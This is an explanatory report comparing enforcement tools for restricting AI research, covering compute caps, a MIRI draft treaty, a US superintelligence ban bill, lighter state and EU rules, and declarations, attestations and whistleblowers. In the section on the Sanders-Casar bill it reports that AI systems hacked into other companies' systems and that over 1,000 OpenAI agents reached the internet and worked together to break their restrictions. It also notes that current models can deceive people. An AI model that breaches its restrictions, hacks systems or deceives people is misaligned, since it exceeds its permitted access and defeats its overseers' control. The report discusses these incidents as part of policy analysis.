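# Enforcement tools for controlling AI research, compared by intrusiveness and effectiveness

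## What controlling AI research means and how its enforcement tools are compared

Controlling AI research means using law to restrict work that makes AI systems more capable. A law or treaty can allow this work under monitoring (controlled research) or forbid it (banned research), and "restricted research" covers both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use these terms in a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people.

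Enforcing any such rule requires detecting violations and imposing consequences for them. Detection is called verification and uses methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. The tools range from a signed declaration, which costs almost nothing, to inspectors permanently stationed in a laboratory and prison terms for offenders.

Many proposals for slowing AI start with chips rather than researchers, which makes sense because chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. The case for also watching the research rests largely on simple arithmetic.

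### Why a cap on computing power wears away

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, names three inputs to AI progress. Compute, short for computing power, is the hardware and the software and infrastructure around it. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into performance. Data is the text, images and machine-made material a model learns from. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

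Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. So a law that caps compute but doesn't cover algorithms allows a little more capability every year, even if the cap stays the same.

Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024, from 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, which is a little under a threefold reduction per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares that figure with estimates for image recognition and for the price of running open models, which are similar. If the rate is rounded to threefold a year, the compute needed falls 243-fold over five years, so a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10^23.

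*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice the earlier rate. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP would then need about 1.3 × 10^22 five years later, a 7,776-fold reduction. The MIRI draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for this capability would fall below that limit in a bit more than four years at the threefold rate, and in about two and a half at the sixfold rate.

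The sixfold figure is shakier than it looks. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of k is 0.168, an average across families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute is exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly sixfold. But the estimate of k is based on only three families of four models each. Depending on the family, the central estimate of the saving is fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that better algorithms never weaken a compute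 cap, while a factor of 50 would make the treaty's threshold ineffective in about fourteen months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It counts improvements made after the main training stage, and it measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. One commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. That objection seems fair if the figure is taken as a measure of the best algorithms. It matters less here, because the commenter granted that later models can match a wasteful one with that much less compute, and someone cheating on a compute cap would be trying to catch up in the same way.

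Algorithms may already matter more than chips inside AI companies. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a regulator who relied on chips alone would have to keep lowering the threshold, while dangerous training became possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough for such training, controlling chips would no longer work. Scher and colleagues therefore pair their chip limits with limits on research.

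### How little research needs

A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Research is even harder to detect. An algorithmic secret can be small enough for one person to carry out of the building in their head, and the experiments behind it may fit on a few machines.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, tried to measure how many innovations could have appeared under various caps on compute. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the original paper, added up the compute used for every model its authors had trained, and noted the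 capacity of their hardware.

About half of the 36 ideas could have been developed under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips, and about half under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices and, at full speed, perform 10^21 operations in a day and a half. Nine of the ideas needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short test, so the two caps do not block exactly the same ideas.

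A university department could own such a cluster. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls that amount of compute "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that would reliably find every such cluster in the world.

Barnett's finding suits his institute's argument, but he publishes the full list with his estimates, so a sceptic can check the calculations. He acknowledges that papers usually omit failed experiments and that his sample misses unpublished work from closed laboratories. On the other hand, most of these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to limit their use, so the estimates may exceed what the work required. The requirements are also growing, with the number of operations rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP (the FLOP figure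 excludes innovations that need almost no computation), and a cap at that level might restrict research.

A bigger problem is that a count of innovations treats a minor tweak and a major breakthrough as equals. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, measured how much compute individual innovations saved. They trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the older version needed. Together, the changes they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested changes brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by Ho and co-authors' 2024 estimate for 2012 to 2023.

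Their explanation is that the gains from better algorithms grow with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times more efficient than its predecessor, the LSTM, at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain for an early version of the transformer is 352 times. The switch to transformers, plus a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data, makes up 88% of the gains they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective, and the five-year estimates above are too pessimistic. The cap would also make good ideas harder to recognise, because the best ones look unremarkable in small tests. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many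 ideas also do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones.

Several points weigh against this. Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling tests on models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the 352 figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up, in which case researchers under a cap would look for a different kind. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with restricted chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if companies compare each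 model with the one just before it. In his made-up example, an apparent gain of just over threefold shrinks to 2.5-fold when compute is held fixed.

The transformer suggests how the two findings fit together. In Gundlach's analysis, it is the innovation that gains most from scale, yet according to Barnett's list, its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design. A compute cap therefore probably slows algorithmic research without stopping it. A hidden group could find a good idea on a cluster too small to be noticed, but it would want a much bigger one to prove the idea and profit from it, and inspectors could find that cluster more easily.

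### How many people, and for how long people

Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend almost entirely on who counts as one. Scher's rough estimates range from thousands, for technical staff at the frontier companies, to tens of millions, for every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. He treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. The definition greatly affects how intrusive monitoring would be. Putting monitoring software on the work computers of 30,000 specialists resembles what banks and defence contractors already do to their staff, while monitoring every programmer in the world would be unprecedented.

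AI systems are also doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged, while people still chose the research directions. In one trial, Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so AI agents, like human researchers, need to test their findings at scale.

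The best outside evidence on the overall effect is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its figures. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and outside inspectors would run into similar obstacles.

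Scher thinks this shift makes enforcement harder in some ways and easier in others. Anyone can copy an AI system, and a copy is harder to find than a person. But reading everything an AI system writes raises far fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's email. Enforcement would change more if AI systems could do all of the research. A secret project now needs chips and rare experts, and experts can talk, resign or defect. A fully automated project would need only the chips and a model good enough to do the work, so there would be far fewer people to interview or to reward for whistleblowing.

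### Who might break the rules

Scher has three sorts of violator in mind, and a tool that works well against one can be useless against another.

The hardest case is a secret state project, such as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence with its own hidden data centres, protected by a professional security service. The authorities may not know that it exists, so their main task is to find it, and they would ask for its records much later, if ever.

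A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has the most skill and equipment, but its location is known, it generally obeys the law, and it has a lot to lose. Inspectors can demand access to its code, chips and staff. The difficulty is making sure that they see everything relevant without taking its trade secrets.

There are also rogue academics and small independent groups, some of whom might break a ban on principle. Scher expects them to advance slowly, if at all, unless one of them finds an entirely new approach. They are numerous and scattered, though some might reveal themselves by publishing.

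### Yardsticks and evidence

Three yardsticks make it possible to compare tools as different as a polygraph and a satellite.

Intrusiveness is how much access a tool requires to people, premises and information, how continuous that access is, and who consents to it. Handing over selected records on request is much less intrusive for a company than having an inspector in the office every day.

Cost includes money and staff, the engineering needed to make a tool work, and the delay to harmless research. Costly tools are often not the most intrusive ones. A lie-detector test costs little and is very intrusive, while tamper-proof monitoring hardware for chips would take years to develop but might barely affect anyone's privacy.

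Effectiveness covers both how likely a tool is to detect or deter a violation in time and how often it accuses innocent people. False accusations are easy to overlook when violators are rare. Suppose 30 people in a field of 30,000 are breaking the rules, and a screening test catches 90% of violators but also wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. It will flag 27 violators and about 1,500 innocent people. Such a test might still be useful for deciding whom to investigate further, but it would be a terrible basis for punishment.

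Claims about effectiveness also rest on evidence of varying strength. The strongest evidence is a field experiment, in which somebody applied a tool to some firms or people and not to others, ideally at random, and compared the results. The historical record is weaker evidence, because a regulator or treaty body has used a tool for years but has no comparison group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which shows that the arrangement is workable but not how many violations it prevented. The weakest evidence is expert judgement alone. Many tools designed specifically for AI research have only this support, because nobody has yet used them to enforce anything.

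Scher's June 2026 paper describes 28 candidate mechanisms, which he picked from a larger set and sorted by target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Controlled work environments |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
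| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing AI systems that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

Scher marks five of the 28 as not really verification, including educating researchers and having leaders stress compliance. The list does not include penalties such as fines and prison.

Scher calls the ranking "an informal assessment". It combines privacy, difficulty and likely effectiveness into one order without scoring them separately, so a tool near the bottom might be ineffective or merely unpleasant. Sting operations, which police have used against drug dealers and weapons buyers, rank below polygraphs, even though Scher notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools.

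## Laws and treaty drafts that would restrict AI research

The strictest plans for controlling AI research are MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 and a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026. Neither is in force. The rules that governments have adopted are much milder and mostly concern finished models and the companies that sell them.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The treaty's members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or four times the limit. People could keep using existing models like it but could not train new ones at that scale.

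If algorithms kept improving, a developer could match R1 within the limit after about nine months at the sixfold yearly saving discussed above, or after about fifteen months at the threefold rate. R1 is nearly two years old, so a developer could probably train a new model of the same quality within the limit already.

The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is a poor way to break the main ban. But it would reach 10^22 in about a week, so its owner could do training that requires approval without anyone noticing. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations on Barnett's list, so the treaty restricts research separately.

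The wording is in *Article VIII*, from a version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would lead to human extinction. The article restricts five kinds of work:

- methods that make frontier models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- training spread across many sites, or designed for consumer hardware
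- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Some of this research would undermine monitoring. If a developer could train a strong model on thousands of home computers, inspectors would learn very little from counting the chips in data centres. Approaches other than machine learning might need far less compute, which would make the FLOP limits ineffective too. Scher and colleagues also worry that another discovery like the transformer might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

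A Research Controls division inside the treaty's international agency would class restricted work as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to "prohibit and prevent" banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. *Article VIII* leaves the division to decide which of the five kinds of work are banned. The division could later change which work is banned or redefine restricted research, following a procedure set out elsewhere in the treaty.

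That flexibility is useful in a field that changes every few months, but it means a researcher could not tell from the treaty whether a project was legal. The first item on the list, read literally, covers much of the ordinary engineering that makes chatbots cheaper to run, though Scher and colleagues intend something narrower, with exemptions for applications such as self-driving cars. The division's rulings would therefore matter more to most researchers than the treaty's text.

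Under the treaty, the United States and China would be the founding members of an executive council, which could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks. Because the two countries don't trust each other, the treaty would also support each side's own verification. To find existing chips, governments would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, informants and short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

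To enforce limits on research, Scher and colleagues propose intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. They say they aim for "non-invasive measures", but intelligence gathering is more invasive than that phrase implies. Inspectors would also check that mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

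*Article VIII* makes each government responsible for stopping banned research on its own territory and sets no fine or prison term. Members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that openly defied the treaty, or a rogue group working towards superintelligence, and could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues do not specify those means, but compare them to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

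They also say the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give unrivalled power to one to ten people. That argument won't reassure readers who doubt that superintelligence is near. The safeguards they propose, such as narrow legal powers and multilateral controls, are barely sketched.

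The argument about timing is better. As long as nobody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on training. Once such a model exists, they would have to control every place where somebody might run it, which would be much more invasive. So a government that waits for clearer evidence of danger may need harsher tools.

None of these proposals is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues write that there is "not yet political will" for their agreement, and that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

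### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would apply in the United States whatever China did.

The sponsors had announced it three weeks earlier, after a run of alarming incidents. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. In another case, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to break their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Outside inspectors will probably miss things too if a company can miss that inside its own network.

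The bill has two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar that would also have banned human-level AI. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

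For AI short of superintelligence, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the treaty's limit. The pause would start immediately and end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

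The most contested part of the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed characteristics include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to hack into computers, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

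Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, objects that existing systems already have these traits. Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, when they announced the bill, that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a developer meant to break the law.

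The objection looks right on the wording that Reason quotes. It is debatable whether Anthropic's doubled pace of improvement, which METR credited mostly to AI assistance, amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but it is much harder to deny that current models can deceive people. Because the ban extends to possession, it might cover someone who had only downloaded an open model. Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, because the pause has a compute threshold, but the objection is to the separate ban on traits.

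The sponsors have a reason to define the offence by traits. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, which makes a compute limit easy to apply, but the limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A rule about what a system can do still applies however little compute the system took. However, developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a laboratory could build an illegal system without knowing it and then spend months disputing the test results.

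Individuals who violated or circumvented the bans would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company.

It is much less clear how anyone would catch violators. Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, but their summary doesn't mention inspectors, a register of chips or rewards for informants.

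The bill also covers less research than its penalties suggest, because its main prohibitions concern AI systems. Someone could apparently invent a better training method and test it on a small model with none of the listed traits without breaking the law, whereas *Article VIII* would restrict that work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, supports part of the plan. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he backs an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, possibly of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, which supports his worry about acting alone. The sponsors' bill would partly address this concern by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on international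 agreements.

Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

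### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November, Casar suggested a more modest "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which according to Reason uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

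A ban like this could be a compromise. Inspectors could concentrate on the few companies whose AI systems are good enough to do research, and could read those systems' logs instead of scientists' email. They would not need to monitor every academic who works on algorithms.

Lawmakers would have difficulty deciding how much help from AI is too much. METR's range for the AI speed-up at Anthropic was so wide that a regulator could not have told whether the company was exceeding a twofold legal limit. A ban on letting AI systems run experiments without human approval would be easier to check, but companies could comply by having an employee approve everything the systems proposed.

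### The lighter rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

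The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). It can also demand documents. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a laboratory that found a far more efficient way to train AI would have no duties to the Commission for the discovery itself.

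California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

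The threshold may already be too high. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Kaplan writes, many models at or near the frontier may not count as frontier models under California law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Large AI developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

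The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors have to check.

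### Shared tools and tools found only in the bans

| Regime | What it restricts or requires | Who enforces it | Heaviest consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters, five kinds of research | Member states, with a council and a technical body | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with listed traits; pauses work at 10^25 operations and above | New federal department | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Bill before Congress |
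| EU AI Act | Safety duties for general-purpose models on the market | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million; loss of market access | In force |
| SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports | New York's attorney general and a new state office | $3 million per repeat violation | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
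| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary | None | Companies preparing |

All six regimes rely on AI companies to report on their own activities, through chip declarations, development plans, incident reports or answers to auditors. Most also let outsiders check at least part of what the companies report. Regimes at both ends of the scale involve whistleblowers, whom California protects and the treaty's members would actively recruit.

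Of the six, only the treaty and the Sanders-Casar bill require a company to get permission before it begins an advanced project, and only the bill includes prison among its penalties. Only the treaty limits how many chips people may keep unmonitored, provides for officials to interview researchers about their work, and has a developed plan for finding covert projects. The European and American rules are designed for companies the regulator already knows about.

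## Declarations, signed attestations and whistleblowers

The least intrusive tools rely on insiders to tell the authorities what their organisation is doing, either because the law requires it or because they choose to speak up. No outsider has to enter the premises. These tools are cheap, and a government could set up most of them within months. Their common weakness is that the people with the most to report often have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

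### Declarations and records

A declaration is a statement in which a laboratory or government lists its own projects, staff and equipment, including any large chip clusters. Filing one proves little, but lying in it can be a separate offence. A prosecutor may find it easier to prove that a declaration was false than that an experiment counted as banned research.

Inspectors can compare a declaration with the laboratory's records. Scher proposes that laboratories keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip activity, and hand over selected items on request. He thinks companies would accept this more readily than a resident auditor, but that it would provide weaker evidence.

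He also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code. In a simple version, the laboratory computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its code, every day and sends it to the inspectors. The hash doesn't reveal the code. If inspectors ask to see the code a year later, they can recompute the hash, which will differ if the code has been altered. However, the laboratory can still keep a second project out of the ledger.

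Small projects are easy to leave out of a declaration. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. An undeclared experiment running on eight of those chips all month would use 5,760, or 0.8%. The laboratory could easily attribute that much to ordinary idle time and crashed jobs.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the classic test of a ban without inspectors. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

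The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its weapons programme anyway. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed.

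The breakthrough in exposing the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an insider, not from declarations. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet reports left the weapons programme out, and for decades most members didn't file every year. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

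The Biological Weapons Convention helped make biological weapons something no government admits to wanting. But the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union continued its own after signing. AI research shares the features that allowed the Soviet programme to continue. The work fits in small facilities, looks much like legitimate science, and tempts each side to assume the worst about the other.

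### Pre-registration of research plans

Under pre-registration, a laboratory describes a project before starting it. A reviewer decides whether the plan is unrestricted, controlled or banned, and inspectors can later compare the work with the plan.

Scher expects registering projects for review mainly to prevent accidents. It also makes it much harder for researchers who skipped the form or lied on it to claim they misunderstood the rules. If a researcher registered a project honestly and the reviewer approved it, the mistake is the reviewer's. Registration would help under *Article VIII*, whose wording leaves researchers unable to tell whether some projects are legal.

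Pre-registration is difficult because nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to, and because review causes delay. American universities already review studies on human subjects in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trials, but both processes are slow by the standards of AI research. Scher suggests automating the review, but AI agents could still run experiments much faster than anyone can describe them. A workable system would therefore probably register whole projects, and companies would learn to describe those vaguely. Pre-registration is also more intrusive than it looks, because a company would have to hand over its best ideas before profiting from them.

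Clinical trials also show how poorly a reporting requirement can work when nobody punishes those who ignore it. US law requires many trials to post their results on a public register within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The FDA had not fined anyone, although it could easily have identified the offenders because the trials were registered with named sponsors and public deadlines. A register of AI research would need someone to chase late and missing entries, and a regulator that imposed penalties.

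### Attestations signed by several employees

Under an attestation requirement, individuals must vouch for their employer. In Scher's version, at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned. He calls this method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

The effectiveness of signed attestations depends heavily on who signs them. Suppose ten people in a laboratory of 500 know about a secret project. If inspectors pick five signatories at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 10%. If the company picks them, it can choose five people who know nothing and will sign in good faith. Asking all 500 is better. If each of the ten who know independently had a 20% chance of refusing to sign a lie, the chance that at least one would refuse is 89%. These assumptions are generous,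 since whoever runs a secret project will choose people who are unlikely to refuse.

Scher's model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Section 302 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports. Section 906 adds prison terms of up to 10 years for knowingly certifying a false report and up to 20 years for doing so wilfully. Many executives responded by having their subordinates sign similar certifications, which spread responsibility down the company and left a paper trail.

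Studies of the effect are less encouraging than the law's reputation. In the summer of 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found essentially no stock market reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) did find share price gains for banks, whose accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to read. However, share prices show whether investors learned something from the signatures, not whether the signatures prevented fraud.

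*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies did less to inflate their profits through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act changed many things at once, so this shift can't be attributed to the certifications alone. Still, an AI laboratory whose staff had to swear that it was not developing new training algorithms might likewise move the work into something the statement did not mention.

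Prosecutors have also struggled to use the signatures. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. One of them, Weston Smith, testified that he had balked at signing in August 2002. He did sign, but went to the authorities the following March. A single case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that an attestation may be more useful for forcing a nervous insider to make a decision than as evidence for prosecutors.

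### How a whistleblower programme works

Whistleblowing is the only tool here that can expose a covert project. A hidden laboratory won't file declarations, but some of its staff might report it. Scher ranks whistleblowing first for this purpose, and an earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), judged it likely to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, calling its effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

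Potential informants first need a safe way to make contact. Encrypted messaging and anonymous browsing protect a message in transit, but they don't help someone whose employer has tampered with their computer or can film their screen. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest in-person visits. The inspecting side would secure a building near the laboratory, and the laboratory would have to send relevant staff there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long conversation would not give an informant away.

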